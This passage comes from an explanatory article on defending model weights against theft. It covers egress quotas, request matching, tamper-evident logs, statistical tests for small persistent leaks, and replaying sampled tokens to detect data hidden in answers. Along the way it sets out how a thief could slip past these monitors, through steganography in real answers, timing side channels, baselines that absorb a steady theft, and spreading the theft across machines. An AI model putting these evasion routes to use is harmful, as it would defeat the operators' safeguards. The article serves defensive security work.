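| Administrators' sessions | 5 MB | A login that a second person approved |
| Copies between sites | None by network | A numbered drive and a receipt at the other end |
| Discarded drives | None readable | A record of destruction |
| Anything else | None | Nothing; the boundary blocks it |

The quotas for downloads, summaries and sessions add up to 45 MB a day, below the 49 MB that the budget allows. They are kept within the budget because an approved purpose doesn't prove that a file contains only what it should.

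Those quotas will annoy researchers who want to analyse large sets of model outputs on their own computers. Greenblatt suggests giving them servers next to the data centre, with their own upload limit, so most of the data never has to leave the site.

Customer answers are too large for the budget, so the company has to match each one to a request. In Greenblatt's design, the outer data centre gives every request an ID, and the inner one returns its answer under the same ID. A gateway between them can reject any answer without an open request, any second answer to the same request, and any answer longer than the request allowed. An intruder on an inference server can't create valid IDs, because the gateway's list is on another machine.

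The intruder could still get valid IDs by having accomplices send ordinary requests from outside. Greenblatt thinks it would be hard to sustain a huge volume of fake traffic. This seems right for a theft that needs a large share of a busy service's traffic, but less certain for one that needs only a few gigabytes a day.

Matching is harder when answers are sent to the customer as the model writes them, because each answer then leaves in many small pieces. An ordinary internet packet carries at least 40 bytes of addressing and control data, which could exceed the compressed text inside it. Greenblatt proposes a custom format that sends ten tokens for each of 128 requests in one message, under a single short ID. Whatever the format, the meter should count every byte on the cable, because a thief can hide data in the control fields too.

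The log should be append-only, so that staff can add entries but not change or delete old ones. To reveal changes, each entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next. An intruder might recompute the whole chain, so the company should copy the latest fingerprint each day to a system that the intruder can't reach.

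At the end of each day, the company works out what it can't explain:

unexplained data = bytes metered − matched answers − approved transfers − known overhead

Overhead includes packet headers and repeated transmissions. Some errors cancel out over time. For example, an answer that starts just before midnight may produce a surplus on one day and a shortage on the next, so a weekly total is more informative than a daily one. But a leak builds up in the running total, where statistical tests can look for a small, persistent excess.

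The accounts have to be very accurate. At 1 TB a day, the service sends out 730 TB in two years, and 36 GB is one part in 20,000 of that. An error of half a percent would be 5 GB a day, enough to hide a serious theft. Computers can count bytes exactly, so the main difficulty is classifying them.

Billing records offer a partial check, because many providers already count the tokens they charge for. A provider would have to subtract hidden reasoning tokens, which customers may pay for but never receive.

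### The same theft in three forms

In this example, a thief controls the servers behind this ledger and wants the full 1 TB. The 5 GB a day in the second and third rows is an assumed limit on what the thief can send without attracting attention in other ways.

| How the weights leave | Rate | Time for a full copy | Effect on the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of every answer | 1 TB a day | 1 day | Customers stop receiving usable answers |
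| In extra messages | 5 GB a day | 200 days | Unexplained data passes 36 GB on day 8 |
| Hidden inside real answers | 5 GB a day | 200 days | The totals balance every day |

The first thief would finish the copy in a day only if nobody reacted to a total failure of the service. A commenter on *text compression can help secure model weights* made this objection, and Roy Rinberg, who wrote the post, agreed that someone would notice. The one-day figure is a worst case in which nobody is monitoring the service.

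The second theft never exceeds the cap or the quota for answers, and adds only 0.5% to the day's traffic. Matching outgoing messages to requests exposes it, because the extra messages don't correspond to any request. If the gateway rejects unmatched messages instead of just recording them, the theft fails on the first day.

Matching can't expose the third theft, because each answer has a valid ID and an ordinary length. To find it, the company has to check the answers themselves, for instance by replaying them.

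Compression makes it harder to hide stolen data in a message but doesn't prevent it. Compressed text has fewer spare bits, so the thief has less room if the company lowers the cap to match. But a decoder can turn even random bits into fluent sentences, because it uses them to choose among likely words. The outer data centre therefore can't take readable decoded text as proof that a message contains no stolen data.

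### What the meter misses

A ledger covers only the exits listed in it. Temporary connections and emergency exemptions tend to outlast their purpose, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it still had to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. One exempted backup job could send out more data than all the other exits combined. Blocking unlisted routes by default helps, provided the company also searches regularly for connections that bypass the boundary.

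A thief who controls the servers that run the counters can make them report any number, and an append-only log will preserve the false figures. Greenblatt recommends splitting the light in the fibre-optic cable between several separate monitoring systems, built from different hardware and with no internet connection. Staff could read the totals from a screen attached to each device. Two meters on the same cable should agree exactly, so any disagreement is a reason to investigate.

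Byte counts also miss side channels, which carry information outside the content of a message. For example, a server could send a message slightly early to mean 0 and slightly late to mean 1. Greenblatt expects a company could keep such channels negligible, but perhaps only if the computers operating the cable remain secure.

Whether they are negligible depends partly on the number of messages. Suppose a thief can hide one bit in the timing of each message. With 500 million complete answers a day, the thief could leak about 63 MB a day and would need 19 months to reach 36 GB. If the service sends each answer in 50 small pieces, the leak grows to about 3 GB a day and reaches 36 GB in under two weeks. Combining pieces from 128 requests in each message cuts the leak to 24 MB a day. Having the gateway send messages on a fixed schedule would remove most of the remaining leak.

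Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks" within the servers, in which a thief takes data out by combining operations that the system permits individually. They report that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

Removable media bypass the network. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. The SL5 draft requires large transfers to be moved onto encrypted drives, which makes it routine to carry storage devices out of the building. The company has to count these devices and record who held each one. Greenblatt would build the data centre with a single entrance, search everyone who leaves, and have maintenance staff work in groups of five who watch one another. Searches are less effective at finding storage devices that contain no metal.

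Backups need the same item-by-item count, since anyone with one encrypted copy and its key has the whole model. A backup may also sit outside the boundary for years, where the meter on the inference servers can't record someone copying it.

Finally, a thief may not need to remove the weights. Greenblatt points out that someone who has broken into the data centre could run the model there without supervision and send out only the answers. He considers this much less harmful than losing the weights, but thinks it could still cause huge problems. The answers might fit within any workable cap, so the company would have to look for the theft in its records of computing time.

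## Testing for small excesses that persist

The ledger's daily total of unexplained data varies even when nobody is stealing. A thief who takes a little every day raises the average total slightly, so the company needs a test that detects this rise without triggering a false alarm on every busy day.

Suppose the daily unexplained amount has a standard deviation of 10 GB, the days are independent, and the company knows the average without theft exactly. Let *x* be a day's amount minus that average, in GB. Then *x* averages 0 without theft and 1 if a thief takes 1 GB a day.

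### A daily limit, a running total and a window

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever *x* exceeds 30 GB, which is three standard deviations. With bell-curve noise, it gives a false alarm about once every 741 days, the same rate as the earlier 130 GB limit. During the theft it goes off about once every 536 days, so it almost never detects the theft. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces limits of this kind to Walter Shewhart's work on factory quality control in the 1920s.

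A running total does better. After *n* days the thief has added *n* GB, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to 10√*n* GB. The theft reaches three standard deviations when *n* = 30√*n*, which is after 900 days and 900 GB. For a thief who takes *δ* GB a day from traffic with a standard deviation of *σ*, the general formula is:

*n* = (3*σ* / *δ*)²

At 3 GB a day, the theft reaches the same level after 100 days, with 300 GB taken. The square-root law for hidden messages is based on the same relation between the size of a leak and the square root of the time available.

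These figures assume that the company checks the total only once, on the last day. If nothing had been stolen, the total would have a 0.135% chance of exceeding three standard deviations. With the theft, the chance would still be only 50%, because noise is as likely to lower the total as to raise it. To have a 90% chance of catching the 1 GB thief, the company would have to wait about 1,830 days.

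Both thieves would exceed the 36 GB loss budget long before that. The slower one reaches it on day 36, when the theft is only 0.6 standard deviations of the total. For the theft to reach three standard deviations by then, the daily noise would have to be 2 GB instead of 10 GB. A company in this position would gain more from making its ledger more accurate than from improving its test.

A running total that starts on the first day of monitoring also includes everything that happened before the thief arrived. A moving window avoids this by adding up only the last *w* days:

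*M*ₙ = *M*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₋*w*

Each day the company adds the newest figure to a running total, drops the oldest and compares the total with a limit. With a 100-day window and a limit of 300 GB, false alarms come roughly once in 25 years, and a thief taking 3 GB a day has about an even chance of triggering an alarm by day 100. But if the thief takes 1 GB a day, the window never contains more than 100 GB of stolen data. Even after 100 days of theft, the chance that the total exceeds the limit on any given day is only about 2%.

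The best window length depends on the size of the change the theft causes (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022, *E-detectors*), and the defender doesn't know that size in advance. Running several windows at once covers more possible sizes but raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Why daily significance tests eventually fail

Checking the running total every day makes a false alarm more likely than checking it once. If nothing is being stolen, a single check has a 0.135% chance of finding the total more than three standard deviations above what is expected. Over 900 daily checks, the chance that this happens at least once is roughly 3%, more than twenty times as high.

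Medical researchers have the same problem when they check the results of a trial before it ends. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the chance of at least one false positive when researchers repeat a test with a 5% error rate as the data accumulate:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
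| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The last row follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, as *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes. Even when there is no theft, random variation will eventually push a running total past any fixed number of its own standard deviations. A stricter limit delays the false alarm but doesn't prevent it.

Pocock's remedy was to make each test stricter. With ten planned looks, a 1% error rate per look gives an overall rate of about 5%. The method requires setting the number of looks beforehand, which suits a clinical trial but not a security team that intends to monitor a data centre indefinitely.

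### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald designed a test for data that arrive one at a time (*Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, 1945). The investigator chooses two acceptable error risks, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to decide between two specific hypotheses. Here, the hypotheses are that nobody is stealing and that somebody is taking *δ* GB a day.

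Each new figure is more probable under one hypothesis than under the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the evidence. The test adds up the logarithms of these ratios. For bell-curve noise, the update is:

*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + (*δ* / *σ*²) × (*x*ₙ − *δ*/2)

*S* starts at zero. With *δ* = 1 and *σ* = 10, a day raises *S* if it is more than 0.5 GB above average, and lowers it otherwise. The company concludes that theft is occurring if *S* rises to ln((1 − *β*)/*α*), and that it is not if *S* falls to ln(*β*/(1 − *α*)), where *α* is the chance of a false alarm when there is no theft and *β* is the chance of missing a real theft. These limits are slightly approximate because *S* can overshoot them on the last step.

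If the company accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the theft, the limits are 4.5 and −2.3. The test takes about 760 days on average to reach a decision when the 1 GB thief is present. A single test on a date fixed in advance would need about 1,300 days for the same error rates. Wald's test takes about 85 days against a 3 GB thief. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

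The guarantee covers only those two hypotheses. If the thief takes 0.5 GB a day, halfway between them, the evidence doesn't tend toward either one, and the test takes about 1,030 days on average to reach a decision. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* says Wald's test likely never became common in clinical trials because it could go on forever in such cases. If the days are independent, the test does eventually end, but the thief may have taken all the data by then.

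Wald's test also ends once it reaches a decision. If a company concludes on day 400 that nothing is being stolen from a server, the test will not detect a theft that begins on day 401.

### CUSUM

E. S. Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, published in 1954, keeps running until it finds a change. It uses Wald's evidence but never lets the total fall below zero. In gigabytes, the update is:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *δ*/2)

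The company raises an alarm when *W* reaches a chosen height *H*. Suppose *δ* is 1 GB and *W* is 40. A day 12 GB above average raises *W* to 51.5. If the next day is 55 GB below average, the sum would be −4, so *W* returns to zero.

The reset prevents earlier innocent traffic from delaying the detection of theft. Without it, a year of innocent traffic would lower the total by about 180 GB, and if a thief then took 1 GB a day, the total would take another year to return to zero.

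Like Wald's test, CUSUM in this form assumes independent days, a known innocent average and spread, and a particular size of theft. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed comparing tests that have the same average time between false alarms by their worst-case average delay in detecting a change. He showed that under these assumptions CUSUM is nearly optimal when false alarms are very rare, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by this standard.

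Raising the alarm height *H* reduces false alarms but delays detection. In the table below, the company has tuned a separate CUSUM to each thief. The figures are approximations for bell-curve noise and a theft that begins when *W* is zero, which is the worst case for the defender.

| Average time to a false alarm | 1 GB thief: alarm height | Average delay and loss | 3 GB thief: alarm height | Average delay and loss |
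|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 197 GB | 243 days, 243 GB | 119 GB | 65 days, 195 GB |
| 10,000 days | 389 GB | 605 days, 605 GB | 193 GB | 114 days, 342 GB |
| 100,000 days | 611 GB | 1,046 days, 1,046 GB | 269 GB | 165 days, 494 GB |

A daily limit that gives one false alarm in 10,000 days would take more than 18 years on average to trigger an alarm during the 1 GB theft. CUSUM takes 605 days, which is still too late to protect the budget.

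Making false alarms ten times rarer adds a roughly constant delay, about 50 days for the 3 GB thief and approaching 460 for the 1 GB thief. When false alarms are very rare, Halme and Koivunen's formula for the shortest achievable delay is approximately ln(*A*)/*I*, where *A* is the average time to a false alarm and *I* is the average evidence per day of theft. For bell-curve noise, *I* = *δ*²/(2*σ*²), or 0.005 for the 1 GB thief. The formula gives the right added delay for each tenfold reduction in false alarms, but at the 1,000-day setting it gives a total delay of 1,380 days for the 1 GB thief instead of 243. It is therefore useful for comparing settings, but the delay itself needs to be calculated numerically.

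The standard safety guarantee is just as cautious. If the alarm height is *b* on Wald's scale of evidence, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed to be at least *e*^*b*. To guarantee 1,000 days this way, the company would set *H* at about 690 GB, although 197 GB is enough. At about 690 GB, the true average would exceed 200,000 days, and the 1 GB thief would go unnoticed for about 1,200 days. Halme and Koivunen note that simulation can find a height that matches the intended rate, but this works only if the company simulates the noise correctly.

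If the company misjudges how fast the thief is taking data, guessing too low delays detection less than guessing too high. At the 10,000-day setting, a CUSUM tuned to 1 GB a day catches the 3 GB thief in about 150 days, compared with 114 for one tuned to 3 GB. A CUSUM tuned to 3 GB a day takes about 930 days to catch the 1 GB thief, instead of 605, because it subtracts 1.5 GB each day and the thief adds only 1 GB. The company should generally tune the test to the slowest theft it needs to stop.

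*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows one simulated run with the same signal-to-noise ratio as the 1 GB theft. Halfway through the run, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see by eye in the plot. A Bayesian relative of CUSUM, which also uses assumed probabilities for when the change will start, took around 500 observations to detect the rise. In the egress example, that would be 500 days, with 500 GB stolen.

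If a daily limit averages 1,000 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one in the first year is about 30%. Managers may misread the average as a guarantee of nearly three years without one. If a false alarm means shutting down the service, the company may prefer to limit the chance that one ever happens. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter standard often means slower detection.

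### E-processes

An e-process can meet the stricter standard. The defender starts with one imaginary pound and bets each day that somebody is stealing. If nobody is stealing, the bets must be fair or worse, meaning that each day multiplies the money by a factor whose expected value is at most one, whatever happened on earlier days. The defender raises an alarm if the money reaches 1/*α* pounds, where *α* is the accepted chance of ever giving a false alarm. For a 1% chance, the threshold is a hundred pounds.

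The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If the activity is innocent, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/*α* is at most *α*. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains this through gambling: in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is no more than half. A gambler who starts with £1 and stops on reaching £100 will still have £1 on average, because the bets are fair. The chance of reaching £100 therefore can't exceed 1%, or the average would be higher.

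A simple factor for the egress example is 1 + 0.01*x*, where *x* is the number of GB above average that day. A day 10 GB above average multiplies the money by 1.1, and a day 10 GB below multiplies it by 0.9. The factor averages 1 on innocent days and 1.01 when the thief takes 1 GB a day. With that theft, the money typically grows by about 0.5% a day rather than 1%, because the defender reinvests it every day and large swings slow its growth (a 10% gain and a 10% loss turn £1 into £0.99). The money reaches £100 after about 930 days. Against the 3 GB thief, with larger bets, it takes a little over 100 days.

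Those times are close to the single-look figures of 900 and 100 days, but here the company can check every morning for as long as it likes. The guarantee holds for any pattern of noise, not just a bell curve, provided the expected value of *x* is never above zero and no day is more than 100 GB below average. A day further below average would make the factor negative.

The company still has to choose how much to bet. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that the evidence grows fastest when the factor is the ratio of probabilities that Wald used. If the company doesn't know the size of the theft, it can divide its first pound between bets suited to different sizes and add up the winnings. With two equal stakes, the total is always at least half what the better bet alone would have earned with the full pound. Splitting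 the pound this way delays detection by at most about 140 days for the 1 GB thief and 15 days for the 3 GB thief.

The threshold of 1/*α* can be higher than necessary. If the company fixes an end date for monitoring, it can sometimes calculate a lower threshold with the same false-alarm guarantee, according to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026). It may lose that guarantee if it keeps monitoring after that date.

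A more serious weakness is that an e-process loses money while nobody is stealing. After 1,000 innocent days, the original pound has typically shrunk to less than a penny. A thief who starts then can steal for about twice as long before the money reaches £100. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process every day and adding them together, which amounts to putting in a fresh pound each morning:

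*M*ₙ = (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1) × today's factor

Raising an alarm at 1/*α* guarantees an average of at least 1/*α* days before a false alarm, so a threshold of 1,000 gives at least 1,000 days on average. However, the company no longer has a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Shin and colleagues demonstrated the approach on the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much for past seasons to provide a reliable threshold. They assumed only that no winning or losing margin exceeded 80 points, and the test detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season.

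Companies can apply the same idea to evidence other than traffic volumes. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applies it to model outputs.

### When the baseline is wrong

Every test described so far requires the company to know the average volume of innocent traffic. If a software update adds 1 GB a day of harmless but unexplained traffic, none of these tests can distinguish it from the theft of 1 GB a day.

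In practice the company has to estimate the average from past traffic. An estimate based on 100 clean days has a standard error of 1 GB, as large as the theft. The estimate has about a one-in-six chance of being at least 1 GB too high, which would hide the theft completely, and the same chance of being at least 1 GB too low, which would make innocent traffic look like a theft.

More monitoring doesn't fix this, because the error in the average is added to the total every day. When the standard deviation of the running total includes uncertainty about the average, a theft that follows *m* days of calibration can never exceed *δ*√*m*/*σ* standard deviations. After 100 days of calibration, the 1 GB theft stays below one standard deviation however long it lasts. For the theft to reach three, the company needs more than 900 days of calibration before it begins. With 1,800 days of calibration,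 the theft would reach three standard deviations after another 1,800 days.

Slow growth in innocent traffic causes a different error. If the innocent average rises by 10 MB a day, the running total passes three standard deviations after about 330 days, even with no theft. Recalculating the baseline from, say, the last 90 days corrects for this growth, but it also gradually absorbs a steady theft into the baseline. A thief taking 1 GB a day adds only about 45 GB to the measured excess before the baseline catches up, which is less than half a standard deviation of a 90-day total. After that, the theft adds nothing more to the excess and can continue indefinitely.

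A thief who is already present during calibration has the same advantage from the start. The company records the theft as normal traffic, and the measured excess stays at zero until the thief stops. A test for unusually low traffic might then detect the drop, but only after the data has been stolen.

The company can rely less on past traffic by calculating the baseline from known causes. It can measure packet headers and retransmissions on freshly installed machines, then predict how much unexplained traffic the main service should produce. It can also require staff to document the cause of any increase, even 1 GB a day, before adding it to the baseline. A thief who has also compromised the freshly installed machines can still corrupt the measurements.

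Correlation between days makes a small excess harder to detect, even when the estimated average is right. If each day has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, high days tend to follow high days, and the noise averages out more slowly. The 1 GB thief's excess then takes about 1,670 days to reach three standard deviations instead of 900. A company that ignored the correlation would underestimate the noise and get more false alarms than it planned for. Halme and Koivunen warn that tests designed to be optimal can perform much worse when their assumptions are even slightly wrong.

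### Choosing what to add together

Instead of adding up all its unexplained traffic, the company could keep a separate total for each machine, user or destination. Suppose the traffic comes from 100 machines with independent noise of 1 GB each, which combine to give the 10 GB in the example. A thief takes a total of 1 GB a day. The table shows how long the theft takes to reach three standard deviations, again assuming the company checks only once.

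| Where the thief takes the data | Total for one affected machine | Total for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All from one machine | 9 days | 900 days |
| 0.1 GB from each of 10 machines | 900 days | 900 days |
| 0.01 GB from each of 100 machines | 90,000 days | 900 days |

If the thief uses only one machine, a total for that machine reveals the theft a hundred times faster than a total for all the machines, after a loss of 9 GB instead of 900 GB. Totals for single machines are useless when the thief spreads the theft across all of them. A thief who knows about these totals can also switch machines every day, so that each one loses 1 GB only once in 100 days.

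Totals by destination could expose that thief if all the data goes to the same place. Traffic to a destination that normally receives almost nothing varies very little, so an extra gigabyte might stand out on the first day. The thief could respond by sending the data to many addresses. The choice of unit therefore matters at least as much as the choice between CUSUM and an e-process.

The company could keep totals for every unit, but each extra test can give false alarms. If each of 100 machines gives one every 1,000 days on average, the company gets one every ten days. To get back to one every 1,000 days across the fleet, it has to limit each machine to one every 100,000 days. For a thief who takes 1 GB a day from one machine, this raises CUSUM's average delay from about 10 days to about 20. The loss of about 20 GB is still within the 36 GB budget, so the extra tests are well worth the longer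 delay here. But with a million user accounts, allowing each account one false alarm every 1,000 days would produce 1,000 a day.

A thief who uses only ten of the 100 machines is harder to catch. If the company knew which ten, their combined total would reach three standard deviations in 90 days. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten machines from 100, too many to test separately. One compromise is to run a CUSUM on each machine and raise an alarm when the sum of the CUSUMs is too high. Each CUSUM resets to zero instead of going negative, so machines with low readings don't cancel the evidence from the others.

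Halme and Koivunen compared more elaborate methods in a simulation with 100 data streams. Methods designed for changes in a few streams worked best when only one stream changed. As more streams changed, those methods lost their advantage, and a method that pools information across all the streams became more competitive. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one method of each kind in parallel, which for the company would mean monitoring single machines and the whole fleet at once.

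E-processes make it easy to combine such tests, because a weighted average of e-processes with fixed weights is also an e-process, even if the machines' traffic is correlated. The company could bet half its first pound on the whole fleet and divide the other half equally among the 100 machines. It would still have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm at £100. To trigger that alarm alone, the evidence from one machine has to grow 200 times larger than if the company had bet the whole pound on that machine. This adds about 11 days if the thief takes 1 GB a day from it.

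## Checking model outputs by replaying them

Weights hidden inside real answers add nothing to the unexplained traffic, so none of these tests can detect them. Because the company can't block those answers, it has to check whether they match what its model should have produced.

### Why filtering the text isn't enough

After "The meeting was", a model might give "postponed" and "delayed" about the same probability. Normally the sampling seed determines which word is chosen, but an attacker who has compromised the server could instead use the choice to send one bit of stolen data.

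Less predictable text can hide more data. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) recorded the probability that three open models gave to each token they produced. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, these probabilities imply an average of about 0.39 bits of unpredictability per token. The average is low because grammar and spelling almost determine most tokens. Even so, a 500-token answer could hide about 24 bytes, more than twice the ten bytes per message in the earlier example.

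The perplexity filters described earlier stop a thief from sending gibberish, but an answer's perplexity depends on what the customer asked for. A list of random numbers is much harder to predict than a list of consecutive numbers, even when both are legitimate answers. Perplexity is also easy to manipulate. When Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model and then adjusted how randomly it picked tokens, its text had the same average likelihood as the original model's, and a detector based on that average did little better than chance.

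Better filters of the same kind won't solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn. It shows that, if ordinary cryptography works, then for any practical filter there is a way to hide nearly as much data as the text's unpredictability allows while triggering the filter hardly more often than innocent text does. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the hiding method is fast enough to use, but it gives little reason to expect that a filter can detect the hidden data. The defender needs information that the text doesn't contain, and the sampling seed provides it. Once the seed is fixed, the model should nearly always pick one particular word, even when many others are plausible.

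### The replay, step by step

Rinberg and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. The gateway that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed, along with the sampling settings and the exact versions of the model and code.
2. A random process that the inference servers can't observe picks some of the logged answers.
3. A separate verification server, with a trusted copy of the model, reads each prompt and answer together in one pass. This gives the model's prediction for every position in the answer.
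4. The server applies the recorded seed to each prediction and works out which token should have come next. It then scores the token that the customer received by how likely honest numerical noise is to have produced it.
5. The security team combines the scores and investigates answers, users or machines that stand out.

The verification server runs the model on the text the customer received and checks each token against the words that came before it. If the server wrote its own answer instead, one harmless difference would spoil the rest of the comparison. For example, if the customer received "the cat sat beside" and the replay produced "the cat sat on", the two sentences would continue differently even though nothing was wrong. A model can also process existing text 3 to 10 times as fast as it can write new text, because it handles all the positions in parallel.

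Other ways of verifying a model's work suit this problem less well than replaying it. A cryptographic proof would need no replay, but one recent system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 15 days for a 500-token answer. Another approach records a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Karvonen and colleagues built a version that can detect a heavily compressed model from two tokens. But a fingerprint only shows that the model processed the text, so a thief could write any text and run the model over it to get a matching fingerprint.

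### Why honest replays differ

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may group its sums differently depending on how busy it is, and the grouping also varies between chips and software. In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token.

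These errors are tiny and rarely change the chosen token. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and merged the answers into a branching tree. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. On a machine the researchers controlled, Llama 3.1 8B had a single continuation at 99.8% of points.

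A company can remove most of this noise by using identical hardware, and software that always adds numbers in the same order. Any mismatch in a replay would then be a reason to investigate. Companies that run several kinds of chip, or update their software often, have to tolerate some noise and measure how much is normal.

### Scoring a token

The method described earlier, which divides an interval among the tokens, is one way to turn a seed into a choice. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, uses another, called Gumbel-Max sampling. The model gives each token a raw score. The seed generates a random number for each token from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the software adds it to the score. The token with the highest total wins:

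chosen token = the *i* with the largest *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for token *i*, *g*ᵢ is the random number and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Over many seeds, each token wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. For a single seed, the winner is fixed. An invented example with *T* = 1 shows how this works after "the cat sat":

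| Token | Model's score | Random number from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 3.0 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| beside | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| under | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The model gives "on" a slightly higher probability, but with this seed it should pick "beside". If the customer received "on", the total for that token was 0.4 below the total for "beside". Karvonen and colleagues score each token by this gap, capped so that a few extreme values don't dominate the average. A matching token scores zero. If the totals for "on" and "beside" had been 3.49 and 3.50, a rounding error could have changed which token was picked, so the defender would have to accept both.

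Rinberg and colleagues convert the same comparison into a probability. They assume that rounding errors follow a bell curve, then estimate how often the served token would be selected with different rounding errors. A token passes if this probability is above a chosen threshold.

### How much honest noise there is

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much outputs vary between honest runs by running three models on two types of GPU, on one chip or four, and with two programs. They then replayed every answer on a single reference setup. The table shows the share of tokens that matched in the replay.

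| What produced the answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, various chips | 99% | 99% | 97–100% |
| A different program | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Model compressed to 4 bits per weight | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The reported match rate of over 98% of tokens doesn't hold for every honest setup. With the larger Qwen model, changing the software caused almost as many mismatches as 4-bit compression. A company should therefore measure the noise on its own machines and, if it can, use the same software for serving and replaying.

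At least three-quarters of the tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model usually gives one token such a high probability that the random numbers don't change which token is chosen. The size of the gap is more informative than the match rate. Across the honest Llama setups, 99.9% of tokens had a gap of 0.15 or less, leaving out the rare tokens that the verifier's sampling settings excluded. With the wrong seed, a tenth of tokens had a gap above 2.

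A single unexpected token is weak evidence, so the defender has to combine evidence from many. With the larger Qwen model, the defender could detect a wrong seed almost perfectly from 100 tokens, and 4-bit compression from 300. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect.

In the simulated fault most relevant to theft, the software ignored the model's preferences in 1% of positions and picked at random between the two most likely tokens. A thief who altered a few tokens would do roughly the same. For the larger Qwen model, the average gap did not reveal the fault when the defender had to allow for honest runs on several kinds of hardware, but a score that counted only the very largest gaps did, given 10,000 tokens. The test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accumulates such evidence over many answers.

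A mismatch isn't proof of theft. Karvonen and colleagues also checked five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They used temperature zero, at which the model always picks its top-scoring token, so no seed is needed. Two companies' outputs differed from the reference at least partly because the companies used an older prompt format. A mismatch with a cause other than theft can still be worth finding. Anthropic once had a bug that stopped its servers from picking the most likely tokens, and nobody noticed for weeks. A company might install replay to catch such bugs and get protection against theft as well.

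Replay also works on old answers. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* notes that shared seeds let a company verify any logged request afterwards. If a company discovers a break-in, it can check answers from the months before, provided it kept the logs and the old model.

Neither group has tested speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a smaller model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. To replay answers generated this way, the company would have to log how each token was chosen and run both models. Small software differences can matter too. For example, some programs skip the random draw when only one token is possible, so a verifier that makes the draw anyway would use the wrong random numbers from then on.

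### Safe, suspicious and dangerous tokens

A single pass mark works badly because a few correctly chosen tokens get very bad scores. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible score, as did a large part of the vocabulary. One cause may be that software usually discards unlikely tokens before sampling, and a rounding error can push a token across the cut-off. If the defender lowered the pass mark enough to accept these correct tokens, a thief could use almost any token.

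Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check, which looks at where the token ranks among the model's raw scores before any random numbers:

| Class | Probability under the seed | Rank in the model's raw scores | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Top 8 | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Outside the top 8 | About 17 bits |

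The main results use a cut-off of 8. A suspicious token is therefore one of only eight candidates and can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a dangerous token could be any token in the vocabulary.

The same reasoning limits the whole theft. If only one token is acceptable at a position, the thief has no choice there and can send nothing. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit, and four allow two. The limit for an answer is the sum over its positions:

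maximum leak = Σ log₂ (number of acceptable tokens at position *t*)

Suppose a 500-token answer has 480 positions with one acceptable token, 18 with two and 2 with four. A thief who sends only acceptable tokens can hide at most 18 + (2 × 2) = 22 bits, or less than 3 bytes, and a real thief would probably hide less. The 22-bit limit applies to any hiding method, so Rinberg and colleagues didn't need to build one.

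A company could tighten the limit further by having its servers pick the alphabetically first token whenever two totals are almost equal. The thief would then have fewer free choices. This takes a little extra computation on the inference servers.

### What the scheme achieved

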